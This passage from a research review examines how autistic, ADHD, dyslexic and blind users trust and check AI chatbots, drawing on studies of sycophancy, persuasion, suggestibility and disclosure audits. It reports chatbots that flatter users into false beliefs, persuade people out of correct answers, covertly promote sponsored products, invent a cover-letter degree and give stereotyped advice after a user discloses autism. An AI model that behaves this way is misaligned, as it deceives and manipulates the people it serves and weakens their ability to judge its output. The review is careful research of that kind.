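The same analysis lists "delusional thinking" as a risk, but this is the researchers' label for a theme in the posts, not a clinical finding. Their examples include ChatGPT accepting people's self-diagnoses and agreeing that it was itself "autism-adjacent", and neither shows that the user had a delusion.

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often involving delusions (false beliefs held firmly despite the evidence) or hallucinations. It is not a feature of autism or ADHD, although a person can have more than one of these conditions. Evidence that chatbots are dangerous for people with psychosis would therefore not show that they are dangerous for autistic people.

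Most of the public evidence about chatbots and delusions comes from individual cases. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases of people becoming convinced of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026). In one case, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. Press reports link serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

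These cases are reason enough for AI companies to act, but they don't show who is most at risk. To find that out, researchers would need to know how many people with and without a history of psychosis use chatbots, and how many in each group develop delusions. Alternatively, an experiment could measure how prone participants are to delusions, then compare how a sycophantic chatbot and a neutral one affect them. This would be hard to do ethically because it might harm the participants who are prone to delusions.

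### How even an ideal reasoner can go wrong

Chandra and colleagues used a mathematical model to show that sycophancy can mislead someone who reasons perfectly. The imaginary user is an ideal Bayesian, which means that she updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, given what she assumes about her evidence. She wants to know whether a claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe, and begins at 50%. In each round of conversation:

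1. She states an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The chatbot looks at two facts. If the claim is true, each fact has a 60% chance of supporting it and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, and may make it up.
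4. She updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each fact changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so she becomes 99% sure of the false view once she has heard 12 more facts for it than against. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. She almost never became 99% sure of the false view with an impartial chatbot, but she did in half of the conversations with one that was always sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in a tenth of its replies misled her significantly more often than an impartial one.

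Preventing the chatbot from making things up reduced the problem but did not remove it. In the model, if the user states the false view, a chatbot limited to true facts can find at least one that supports it 64% of the time, whereas an impartial chatbot would report such a fact 40% of the time. Once the user is more than about 71% sure of the false view, the facts she hears push her further towards it on average. Hearing three more misleading facts than accurate ones is enough to take her past that point.

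*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a similar process, in which an AI provides examples that fit the user's current guess. Suppose someone has to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 and guesses "even numbers that go up by two". An AI that responds with 8, 10, 12 will make her more confident, even if the real rule is "any numbers in increasing order". She needs an example that her guess rules out, such as 1, 2, 3.

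Warning users may not be enough either. Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how sycophantic it is. This user became convinced of the false view less often, but the risk remained. Torres also came to suspect his chatbot was sycophantic, but continued to spiral.

Even an ideal reasoner can be misled, but the risk differs between users. In the model, a user who starts out more confident in the truth is less likely to end up convinced of the false view, so two people who reason in exactly the same way can face different risks.

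The simulated user hears only from the chatbot, but other sources of information should matter too. If she also heard two randomly chosen facts from elsewhere for each one from a sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts, only 48% of the facts she heard would support the false view, even once she was convinced of it, so on average the evidence would lead her back towards the truth. Isolation could therefore make sycophancy more dangerous for anyone, autistic or not, because fewer people would be there to contradict the chatbot.

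## Are some people easier for an AI to persuade?

A sycophantic AI leaves a user's mistake uncorrected, but a persuasive one can also talk her out of a right answer. This could happen when an overseer spots an error and then discusses it with the system that made it. Experiments on AI persuasion rarely record participants' diagnoses. Research on how autistic people and people with ADHD respond to pressure and deception does, but it comes mostly from police interviews and rarely involves AI.

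### How a good record makes an AI more persuasive

Jones and colleagues' main results on feedback come from the third of their four experiments. In it, 420 students answered questions and then received an AI assistant's advice on five of them. Some students discussed each question with the assistant, and others saw only a one-line hint. The assistant was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all four, and half of the students learned the correct answer each time. For the fifth question, the researchers picked one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

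The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer to the fifth question.

| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students learned to discount an assistant that kept making mistakes. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no statistically significant difference (38% versus 48%).

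The 67% is the share of these students who followed the assistant when it was wrong, after correctly learning that it was reliable. They had learned from feedback how far to trust the assistant in general, but this did not help them recognise a bad argument. Many AI systems that people oversee are usually right, so their overseers may resemble this group more than the group that saw four errors. For them, feedback on past answers could increase over-reliance.

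Confidence gave some protection against false claims. When people were about 50% confident in their answer, the assistant persuaded them almost as easily of false claims as of true ones. At 90% confidence, true claims had an advantage of about 17 percentage points, mainly because people who were confident and right were harder to persuade. But 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so a generally confident person would also hold on to many mistakes.

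The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human persuaders, who were other participants given the same instructions. The AI won agreement 83% of the time and the humans 65%. On the last question, the AI succeeded 55% of the time when it had a record of two right answers out of four, and 90% when its record was perfect. The same difference in record had no significant effect on the humans' success (45% and 51%). People may therefore respond differently to an AI than to a person who behaves the same way, which is a reason for caution about applying research on human pressure to chatbots.

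### Which traits predicted resistance

In the first three experiments, students also completed a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion, with ten subscales for different traits. Within individual experiments, the total score was only weakly and inconsistently related to persuasion. When Jones and colleagues pooled the three, each extra standard deviation in the score was associated with 3.9 percentage points more persuasion (p = .005) and a 3.0-point larger shift in confidence towards the assistant's answer. The estimates were similar in all three experiments, so the inconsistency probably reflects small samples.

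Need for cognition accounted for most of this link. Each additional standard deviation in need for cognition was associated with 3.9 points less persuasion and 3.6 points less movement in confidence. After correction for the number of subscales, the result for confidence remained significant (p = .009), but the result for changed answers narrowly missed significance (p = .054).

No other subscale was significant after correction. Premeditation, or thinking before acting, was the subscale closest to ADHD. Students lower in premeditation were slightly easier to persuade, by 2.5 points per standard deviation, but this was not significant even before correction (p = .075). This is very weak evidence about impulsive students and even weaker evidence about people diagnosed with ADHD.

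Even need for cognition has a small effect, implying a gap of about 8 points between a student one standard deviation above average and another one below. The assistant's record made a difference of 46 points in conversations with feedback. If people with a particular diagnosis differed from others by half a standard deviation in need for cognition, that alone would predict a gap of about 2 points. An experiment with one conversation per person would need about 10,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that gap. A diagnosis could still matter more if it also affects other things, such as how quickly someone reads the AI's argument.

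The pooled analysis also includes conversations in which the assistant argued for the right answer, and Jones and colleagues do not report whether need for cognition made people more resistant to false arguments than to true ones. Students who enjoy thinking may simply be harder to persuade, whether the argument is true or false.

The result also seems to conflict with the earlier experiment on meals, in which people high in need for cognition followed wrong suggestions more often than others. The number of options might explain the conflict. A careless person who picks one of two answers at random will match the AI half the time, but one who picks from ten ingredients will usually choose something else and so appear to resist the AI's suggestion.

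The students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability answered more questions on those subjects correctly, but the assistant persuaded them about as often as it persuaded the others. Few students claimed advanced knowledge, so professionals might be harder to persuade.

### Other experiments on persuasion

Most studies of AI persuasion measure its average effect. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found AI about as persuasive as people, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. The results varied widely between studies. To explain the variation, the researchers compared AI models, topics and conversation formats, but not the characteristics of the people the AI tried to persuade.

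In a shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles counted as sponsored. Among people using a search engine that listed sponsored titles first, 22% chose one, compared with 61% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them.

Only 22% of the people who used this persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, but about 80% of the books this group then named as promoted were sponsored. The researchers do not identify what set this group apart, and they leave traits such as knowledge of AI to future work. A similar experiment that recorded diagnoses could test whether autistic shoppers, for example, notice the bias more or less often than other shoppers.

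### Messages written for one person

An AI that knows something about a user can tailor its arguments to them. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues as showing that personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81%. That would raise a 40% success rate to about 55%. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, explain that the comparison was with human opponents, although the first paper describes it as a comparison with a persuader without personal information. The figure therefore combines the effect of personal information with any advantage the AI had over people.

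Other results are mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites large studies in which personalised messages worked little better than strong generic ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised larger donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones.

A message aimed at "autistic users" could fail in the same way, because people who share a diagnosis differ so much. An AI that learned from one user's replies might avoid this problem without needing to know the diagnosis.

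Eder and colleagues tested a different kind of tailoring, matching the AI's personality to the user's. They had 1,000 people in the UK discuss topics such as higher taxes for the rich with an extroverted or introverted AI that argued for one side. Matching personalities did not change how far the AI moved people's opinions. Participants rated an AI that shared their opinion as more persuasive, but changed their minds more after talking to one that disagreed.

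Chance may explain part of that last result. People whose first answers happen to be extreme tend to give milder ones the second time, and the experiment had no comparison group that skipped the conversation. Still, asking people with ADHD how persuasive they find a chatbot may not reveal how much it persuades them.

### Training people to resist

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested two short lessons on 274 US adults. One group watched a video on the history of AI. The other spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training, for example by predicting the next word and producing persuasive messages. Everyone then talked to an AI that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money for no stated reason, or steered them towards certain hotels. The participants knew they would not lose real money.

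The role-play reduced the odds of persuasion by an estimated 42%, with a margin of error from 4% to 65%. If the AI would otherwise have persuaded half of the participants, a 42% reduction in the odds means it would persuade about 37%.

The training improved people's self-rated knowledge of AI, but neither this knowledge nor trust in AI predicted whether the AI persuaded them. Participants who reported more previous experience with persuasion were easier to persuade. The persuasion rate fell for both the charity and the suspicious request, so the training may have made people more resistant in general without improving their judgment. Fan and colleagues do not report whether the training helped some people more than others.

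### Believing a claim and going along with it

Psychologists who study police interviews distinguish suggestibility from compliance. A suggestible witness may come to believe a false detail in a question, while a compliant witness knowingly goes along with the questioner to please them or avoid conflict. *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility* explains that suggestibility depends on what people believe and on how well they keep track of where their memories came from.

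An overseer can let an AI's error through by believing a false claim or by approving an output she thinks is wrong. In the first case, she needs better evidence or more time to check the claim. In the second, she needs a way to object without trouble.

In the standard test of suggestibility, an interviewer asks leading questions about a story, criticises the person's answers, and asks again. In *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate to immediate and delayed suggestibility*, compliance was most strongly related to accepting misleading questions after this criticism. Compliance was not significantly related to delayed suggestibility, which reflects whether misinformation has entered a person's memory. Someone can therefore give way under pressure without changing what they believe.

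The AI experiments seem mostly to have changed people's beliefs. In the first of Jones and colleagues' experiments, students' average confidence in their answer to the final question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it. They gave that answer on a separate screen, so they had little reason to humour the assistant. When Salvi and colleagues offered shoppers a dollar in exchange for their book, those the chatbot had tried to persuade kept it about as often as the others. After the researchers revealed the manipulation, the share who kept the book fell by only about 5 percentage points.

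### Autistic people and people with ADHD under questioning

*Identification and support of autistic individuals within the UK Criminal Justice System* reports that the limited research on autistic adults suggests they are no more suggestible than other people but may be more compliant. It cites a study in which 26 autistic adults were more willing than non-autistic adults to give an interviewer extra time for free, and also described themselves as more compliant. The sample was small, and agreeing to help a researcher is a mild form of compliance.

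People with ADHD also appear no more suggestible than others, but they answer "don't know" more often. The same paper links ADHD to higher rates of false confession, which it attributes to lower resilience under police pressure and attempts to make it stop. People who confess for these reasons may not believe they are guilty.

*The contributory role of an autistic presentation to miscarriage of justice*, a paper about a murder case in New Zealand, suggests that eagerness to please, fear of authority and social anxiety may make some autistic people compliant. After hours of questioning, the police asked the suspect, Mr Hall, whether he was tired, and he replied "No, I'm alright". The paper suggests that he may have been tired but wanted to please them. If so, he was being compliant when he denied being tired, which shows how hard it can be to identify compliance from a transcript.

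### Telling liars from truth-tellers

Dando, Buchanan and Maras (2026), in *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies*, tested whether autistic people are easier to deceive. They showed 201 autistic and 193 non-autistic adults one short video each, in which a woman either lied or told the truth about an incident she had witnessed. When she lied, 74% of the autistic participants believed her, compared with 56% of the non-autistic participants. When she told the truth, the figures were 68% and 70%.

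Dando and colleagues suggest that the autistic participants may have been more inclined to believe people. But people who were simply more trusting would also have believed the truth-tellers more often, and the autistic participants did not. The percentages better fit a difference in the ability to tell lies from truth. They imply a sensitivity (d′) of about −0.2 for the autistic group and 0.4 for the others, so neither group was good at telling them apart.

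The study used only two liars and two truth-tellers, so the result may depend on those four women. Participants reported their own diagnoses. The autistic group scored much lower on a short test of social understanding, including its questions about physical events (2.5 out of 6, compared with 4.4). The groups may therefore have differed in something more general, such as attention or effort.

The autistic participants were also more confident in their judgements (6.6 out of 10, compared with 5.3). In Hartman and colleagues' study, by contrast, autistic employees gave lower estimates of their own test scores. Assuming that autistic people are generally more or less confident is therefore a poor basis for predicting how easily an AI could persuade them.

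Text from a chatbot would change the task. Among the autistic participants who explained their decisions, 82% mentioned a conflict between the woman's words and her body language, and a text chatbot has no body language to confuse them. But the liars also gave about half as many details as the truth-tellers, and a chatbot can invent any number of details.

According to *The Brunswik Lens Model*, autistic adults are victims of some kinds of fraud more often than neurotypical adults, but it is unclear why. They might miss signs of deceit, they might recognise the deceit and comply anyway, or fraudsters might target them more often.

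### When these findings would apply to a chatbot

*Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* describes a model in which people accept a suggestion only if they are uncertain, trust the questioner and feel they ought to know the answer. Chatbot users often meet the first two conditions. They tend to ask about things they do not know, and in Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it on the first question. The third condition may apply more to overseers than to casual users, because an overseer's job is to know the answer.

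Suggestibility tests also concern memories of a story, while chatbots mostly make claims about the world. Using the tests to predict who will believe a chatbot means assuming that the same people accept both kinds of falsehood. Even if they do, neither autistic people nor people with ADHD appear to be more suggestible than others, so the existing findings give no reason to expect either group to believe a chatbot more readily.

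The findings on compliance apply to chatbots only if people feel social pressure from them. *The Role of the Face Itself in the Face Effect* found that people comply with requests made in person partly because they anticipate the other person's expression, and that the effect is weaker when the face is inexpressive. A text chatbot has no face, and its user can close the window. Lazzaro and colleagues found that autistic and non-autistic people both conformed less to computers than to people. Compliance in a police station may therefore not predict compliance with a text chatbot well, though it may better predict compliance with an AI that has a voice and an animated face.

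An overseer may also feel pressure from people, such as a manager who wants her to clear a queue of cases. A compliant employee might then approve an output that she knows is wrong. Someone with ADHD might do the same to end a tedious review, but only if approving is the quickest way to finish. Some suspects similarly confess to end an interview.

The screen's design could make this worse. In a police interview, a person can resist a leading question by saying "I don't know", but a screen that offers only "accept" and "reject" removes that option. A third button that sends the case to a colleague would restore it. To find out whether an overseer believed the AI or merely went along with it, researchers could record her decision and then ask her privately whether she thought the output was right.

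## When output is hard to check or changes with a diagnosis

A person who reasons well and resists pressure can still trust an AI too much if she can't check its answers, or if it gives her worse answers than it gave its testers. In either case, changing the system would probably help more than changing her, as supporters of the social model of disability would expect.

Blind people who use AI to describe pictures have extreme difficulty checking its output. Blindness is not a form of neurodivergence, and a blind person's attention, memory and reasoning need not differ from anyone else's. So if blind users miss errors that sighted people catch, the most likely reason is that they cannot see the picture.

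### Explaining away a wrong caption

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) studied how six blind or visually impaired people made sense of automatic captions. The participants trusted the captions a lot. When a caption did not fit the rest of a post, they filled in details to make the two consistent.

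Suppose a friend writes "Home at last!" above a photo of her sofa, and the software captions it "an aeroplane on a runway". A sighted reader would spot the mistake at once, but a blind reader might conclude that the friend took the photo as she landed, and her message would not contradict this.

Such a conclusion can be reasonable, depending on how often captions are wrong. Suppose that 5% of right captions and half of wrong ones seem not to fit the post. If a fifth of all captions are wrong, a caption that seems not to fit is wrong 71% of the time. But a reader who believes that only 2% of captions are wrong would put the chance at 17%, and would sensibly look for another explanation. The two estimates differ only because of what the reader knows about the software.

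Wording can supply some of that knowledge. In an online experiment with 100 blind or visually impaired people, MacLeod and colleagues varied how captions expressed the software's confidence. People were more likely to blame a mismatch on the caption when it emphasised the chance of being wrong, and more likely to assume that some detail was missing when it emphasised the chance of being right. The two wordings can give the same information, since a 20% chance of being wrong is an 80% chance of being right. Emphasising the chance of error might also make people doubt correct captions.

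### Checking without seeing

AI descriptions have since become longer and more fluent, and the remaining errors can be small. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads "6mg" on a medicine label as "8mg". It cites research in which blind users were more inclined than sighted evaluators to find a model's answers plausible.

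Blind people have developed many ways to check what an app tells them. They touch or smell the item, retake the photo from another angle, or try a second app. They also notice details that don't belong, such as an accordion in a kitchen. When the stakes are high, they often ask a sighted person. These methods take time and catch only some errors. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites a study in which blind and low-vision people used an app to identify groceries such as soda and crisps. They noticed only half of its mistakes, even after repeated attempts, perhaps because the packages were similar in shape and size.

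The means of checking can be inaccessible too. In *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), disabled researchers who studied their own use of AI found that they often could not use the source material, the output or the checking tool. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about scientific documents and identifies the parts each answer is based on. The paper acknowledges that this may not be a practical check for a blind reader, who would still have to go back to the original PDF or a data file. Links to sources are a common safeguard against AI errors, but they only help people who can use those sources.

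Chen and colleagues tested a way to check image descriptions without seeing the image. Their system prompts three AI models to describe an image three times each, then compares the nine descriptions. A summary lists where the descriptions agree, where they differ and what only one model mentions. A second format puts the differences into a single description, such as "the chair is red, pink, or magenta".

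In one experiment, 15 blind and low-vision people identified unreliable claims 4.9 times as often with these two formats as with a single description. Fourteen of them preferred to have the variations. Their preference is encouraging because people in the experiment with meals tended to dislike the designs that protected them best.

The figure of 4.9 is hard to interpret on its own, since a rise from 10% to 49% and a rise from 2% to about 10% would both produce it. Participants also rated the models' answers as less reliable overall, so part of the gain may have come from greater doubt about every answer rather than better calibration. Comparing descriptions also fails when the models share a mistake. If a blurred label leads all three to read "8mg", the nine descriptions will agree, and the user will have more reason to believe the wrong dose.

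### When the text is the obstacle

Unlike a blind person checking a caption, a dyslexic person checking an AI's rewrite of her email knows what the text is meant to say. But reading it closely enough to check that it says this is slow and tiring for her.

Carik and colleagues found signs of this on Reddit, where they searched 61 neurodivergent communities for discussions of AI between November 2022 and January 2024. They read and classified 1,653 posts, comments and replies from 27 communities for autism, ADHD, social anxiety and dyslexia, the only groups with enough posts to analyse. Among the entries from dyslexia communities that described a challenge, 73% were about the reliance on text. One user doubted that ChatGPT was any help, because "we still need to read responses".

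The percentages in the paper suggest that this 73% was only about eight of 11 entries. The posts show that some dyslexic people have the problem, but not how common it is.

Having the text read aloud helps with some errors but not others. If an AI changes "causal" to "casual", a dyslexic writer may overlook the change on the page but hear it at once. Listening won't reveal a change from "complement" to "compliment", because the two words sound the same. Another dyslexic user argued that AI tools help people find and fix their mistakes. That may well be true, but someone who needs help with spelling is also less able to notice a bad correction.

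Carik and colleagues' posts are about experience, not accuracy, and direct tests of dyslexic people judging AI text seem rare. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) mentions LaMPost, a 2022 prototype that helps dyslexic adults write emails. The prototype attracted interest but revealed the limits of the language models of the time.

There is even less evidence about people with intellectual disabilities, which involve lasting difficulties with reasoning, learning and everyday skills. Searches found no study of how well they judge a chatbot's answers. Plain language would help many of them understand an answer but would not show them whether it was true. A simplified answer might even be harder to check if it left out details that would reveal a mistake.

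In *A scoping review of inclusive and adaptive human–AI interaction design*, Xu, Liu and Xia (2025) reviewed 117 papers on AI for neurodivergent people and found that most lacked neurodivergent participation.

### The same question with and without a diagnosis

A system can also cause misplaced trust by giving some people different answers. Wohn and colleagues tested this by asking six language models for advice and changing only what the user disclosed.

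The researchers took 12 documented stereotypes of autistic people and wrote a dilemma for each. In the dilemma for the stereotype that autistic people are introverted, for example, a tired user asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. The six models each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, giving 120 per stereotype.

Every model then answered every variation ten times in each of four conditions, producing about 345,000 responses. The user disclosed nothing, disclosed autism, claimed the stereotypical trait (such as being introverted) or claimed the opposite trait. The last two conditions tested whether a dilemma measured the stereotype, and in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype, the trait significantly changed the advice.

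Disclosing autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations. The changes were most consistent in four dilemmas.

| Dilemma | More common advice after disclosure | Models with a significant change | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join colleagues for drinks or rest | Decline | 6 of 6 | 0.79 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Suggest a favourite film or try a new one | Choose the favourite | 6 of 6 | 0.73 (DeepSeek-V3) |
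| Go on a date or stay at home | Stay at home | 5 of 6 | 0.40 (Llama 4 Scout) |
| Confront a rude stranger or let it go | Let it go | 5 of 6 | 0.20 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |

The gap is how much lower, in relative terms, the rate is without a disclosure than with one. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining the invitation 15.5% of the time without a disclosure and 74% with one, a gap of 79%. On average, disclosure made the models 2.4 times as likely to recommend declining. Claude raises that average, since the other five models' gaps correspond to factors between 1.7 and 2.1.

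Stereotypes do not fully explain the changes. If a model treated "I am autistic" as if it meant "I am introverted", both statements should have changed its advice most in the same variations. This was partly true for invitations and familiar choices. For dates and confrontations, the two patterns had little in common, and the average correlation for each model ranged from 0.01 to 0.33. The models may have become more cautious when told that the user was autistic, or they may have recommended what they predicted an autistic person would want to hear, which would be a form of sycophancy.

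The audit did not include a neutral disclosure, such as "I am left-handed" or "I have asthma". Any personal statement might therefore have caused some of the change, although this seems unlikely to account for a rise from 15.5% to 74%. The models also had to choose one of two options, whereas real users can ask a follow-up question or get an answer that recommends neither. All six models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

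Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) found similar assumptions in one of the same models, GPT-4o-mini, in *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*. They had it play four characters, one of them autistic, working together on a task. They ran 120 simulations and then interviewed the characters. The model tended to portray the autistic character as struggling and the others as responsible for accommodating that character. This assumption that autistic people struggle socially might well lead a model to advise them to stay at home.

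### Why ordinary tests would miss the change

A company that tests a chatbot usually sends it questions without saying who is asking. A tester who sent the invitation dilemmas to Claude 3.5 Haiku this way would find that it recommends declining about one time in six, but the rate is very different for users who mention autism.

Monitoring the chatbot after release might not reveal the difference either. If 2% of the people asking about invitations disclosed autism, the overall rate of advice to decline would rise from 15.5% to only 16.7%. To find the difference, the company would have to compare replies with and without a disclosure, as Wohn and colleagues did.

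The user is in an even worse position, because she receives only one reply. She can judge whether it sounds sensible, but she cannot tell that the model would have recommended the opposite if she had left out the sentence disclosing her diagnosis. She may not remember disclosing it. Some chatbots draw on previous conversations, so a remark about autism in March could influence advice about a party in June.

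She can't see the other reply, which would reveal the problem, just as a blind person can't check a caption against the picture. An autistic person who is excellent at spotting errors would have the same difficulty, because the reply may contain no visible error.

One of the autistic people Wohn and colleagues interviewed suggested asking the same question with and without the disclosure and comparing the answers. Chen and colleagues' system does something similar with image descriptions. The comparison would work best in two separate conversations with the chatbot's memory turned off. A single pair of answers might still differ by chance, because models vary from one reply to the next. A tool that asked several times and summarised the differences would be more reliable.

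### Protective or patronising advice

Wohn and colleagues showed 11 autistic adults examples of the changed advice, and the participants were divided. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, and said such advice could do real harm. Another thought the same advice made some sense. A third appreciated the caution because she did not want a chatbot to push her into something that would lead to burnout.

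The researchers call this tension the safety-opportunity paradox. Individual participants also felt it, finding the cautious advice helpful in one situation and patronising in another. Most said they would still disclose autism when asking a chatbot for personal advice, and some preferred to describe particular traits or needs.

Because of this disagreement, a change in advice is not necessarily an error. An autistic person who finds noisy bars exhausting may be glad that the chatbot took her autism into account. Another who is lonely and wants friends may need encouragement to go. The models' mistake was to make the same adjustment for both because they share a diagnosis.

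The interviews also give reason for caution about models' explanations, because participants judged the advice more favourably after reading a model's explanation for one of its decisions. They had first seen charts of how often disclosure changed the advice, and many had assumed that the models' reasoning was biased or condescending. After reading that the model's stated reason was the autistic person's comfort, one participant said she had "jumped to a conclusion" that was too negative.

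She may have been right about the tone, but an explanation of one reply cannot show how the model would have answered without the disclosure, which the chart measured. A reason such as "you may need time to recover" sounds considerate whether it reflects something the user said or an assumption about autistic people in general. Wohn told PsyPost, in Petrova's *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice* (2026), that "AI is very good at seeming reliable", and that this is more worrying when its biases are systematic.

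### A job coach that invented a degree

People using a chatbot to apply for a job should easily spot some of its errors, because the errors are about themselves. In *Understanding Human-AI Misalignment in LLM-Based Job-Seeking Support for Neurodivergent Users*, Hall, Ma and colleagues (2025) examined a career-support chatbot based on GPT-4. Mentra, an employment platform for neurodivergent people, had given it access to users' profiles, including their work history, strengths and diagnoses. The researchers analysed 348 conversations with 271 users, most of them autistic, and interviewed 15 neurodivergent people.

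The chatbot often misrepresented its users. In one cover letter it invented a bachelor's degree in graphic design. It also used stock phrases such as "works well under pressure" and "thrives in fast-paced environments", which describe the kind of workplace some users were trying to avoid. It had their profiles but used them only superficially. For instance, it missed that one user preferred freelance work.

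A user knows whether she has a degree, so she has the facts to catch that error, but she still needs to read the letter carefully and feel able to object. Many participants lacked the confidence to correct the chatbot, and some took its mistakes as a sign of their own shortcomings. Participants who knew more about AI could get better results by giving the chatbot explicit instructions.

This suggests that misplaced trust can depend on the user as well as the system. The chatbot produced the false or unsuitable descriptions, but the user's confidence and skill partly determined whether they reached an employer. Her confidence may reflect how other people have treated her. Someone who has often heard that she presents herself badly has a reason to suspect that the chatbot's description is better than her own.

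The study did not include neurotypical job-seekers, who may also receive invented qualifications and clichés. Blind job-seekers have similar complaints. In *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), one participant with a degree in social work described receiving irrelevant suggestions, including nursing jobs, and another complaint was that a job site kept recommending inaccessible jobs. Part of the problem may therefore be that these systems work badly for anyone with an unusual history or needs.

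It is also unclear whether the diagnoses in the profiles made the chatbot's answers better, worse or no different, because the researchers did not give it the same profiles with the diagnoses removed. In a related complaint, the autistic workers in Jang and colleagues' study said the model assumed facts about their situation instead of asking.

### Changes in style, layout and substance

A model's reply can change in several ways when the model is told that a user is neurodivergent, and not all of them affect whether the user should trust the reply. Gupta and Buryi propose a framework that separates surface changes, such as a warmer tone or fewer hedging words, from structural changes, such as more headings or more detailed steps.

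They tested newer models than Wohn and colleagues did, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered 24 questions under three conditions. In the first, it received no background information. In the second, it received a profile of a user who was autistic, dyslexic or had ADHD, or who was both autistic and had ADHD. In the third, it received the profile and instructions to structure the reply clearly, break tasks into steps, avoid advising the user to hide their traits, and acknowledge the user's experience before giving advice.

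With the profile and instructions, replies were about 22% longer than with no background information and had about two more headings. Each numbered step had about 13 more words. Gupta and Buryi conclude that the models reorganised their answers and did not merely change the tone. However, the instructions asked for headings and concrete steps, so this result mostly shows that the models followed the instructions. A reply can also have more headings without recommending anything different. The framework's "structural" changes therefore differ from those in Wohn and colleagues' audit, where the advice itself switched from one option to the other.

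The most important result for oversight is a drop in softening words, such as "maybe", "might" or "could", which Gupta and Buryi classify as a surface change. Without background information, the models used about two of these words per reply. With a profile, they used fewer than 0.5, whether or not they also received the instructions. Some autistic users would welcome this directness. But if "might" signalled that the model was unsure, removing it makes the answer sound more certain without making it more accurate. A user who relies on such words to decide what to check would then check too little.

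Some of the missing words were probably only politeness. "You could try a timer" expresses no doubt about a fact, and "try a timer" is clearer. To tell whether the models removed real warnings, a researcher would need to compare how often they hedged on right answers and on wrong ones.

Gupta and Buryi also measured how much replies encouraged masking, which means hiding neurodivergent traits to fit in. In one question, a user said their boss kept telling them to "read the room" and that they wanted to force themselves to act more normal. Without background information, both models gave practical advice on acting more normal. With the instructions, both rejected the idea that the user had to act normal and offered ways to work out what the boss meant.

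When the models had both the profile and the instructions, the average score for encouraging masking, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 0.56 to 0.31 for Claude and from 0.78 to 0.50 for GPT-5. (Another passage in the paper gives slightly lower final scores.) The profile alone made almost no difference. Telling a model about a diagnosis may therefore change how its answers sound without making the advice safer.

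Two AI judges gave these scores, and no neurodivergent person rated the replies. The judges did not agree reliably on whether replies were stereotyped or patronising, so the study cannot show whether newer models have overcome the problems in the audit. The profiles also listed each user's preferred format and tone, so a user who says only "I am dyslexic" might get a different response.

### From changed output to misplaced trust

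The worries about over-reliance that some users expressed in the Reddit study are weak evidence that they accept wrong answers. The published percentages suggest that only about nine of the entries raised such worries, and these were mostly about something else. One autistic user feared giving up real friends because ChatGPT was easier to talk to, and another thought that relying on AI might weaken social skills. Someone could depend on a chatbot for company in this way and still reject every wrong answer it gave.

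More entries expressed concern about false information, which was the most common worry in the autism, ADHD and dyslexia communities. One user warned others to verify what AI says about autism. So some neurodivergent users know that chatbots make mistakes, but people can know this and still accept a particular mistake.

The audit has a different limitation, because its questions have no right answers. Nobody can say in general whether a tired person should go out for drinks. To study calibration, researchers would need questions with known answers, such as how much notice an employee must give or whether two medicines are safe together. They could then test whether a disclosure makes a model less accurate. Gupta and Buryi cite an earlier study in which a demographic identity greatly affected a language model's reasoning, but that study assigned the identity to the model, not the user.

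If accuracy did fall, even a careful user could trust a chatbot too much. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time in published tests, but only 75% of the time for people who disclose a diagnosis. A user who discloses a diagnosis and bases her trust on the published results will expect one wrong answer in ten but get one in four.

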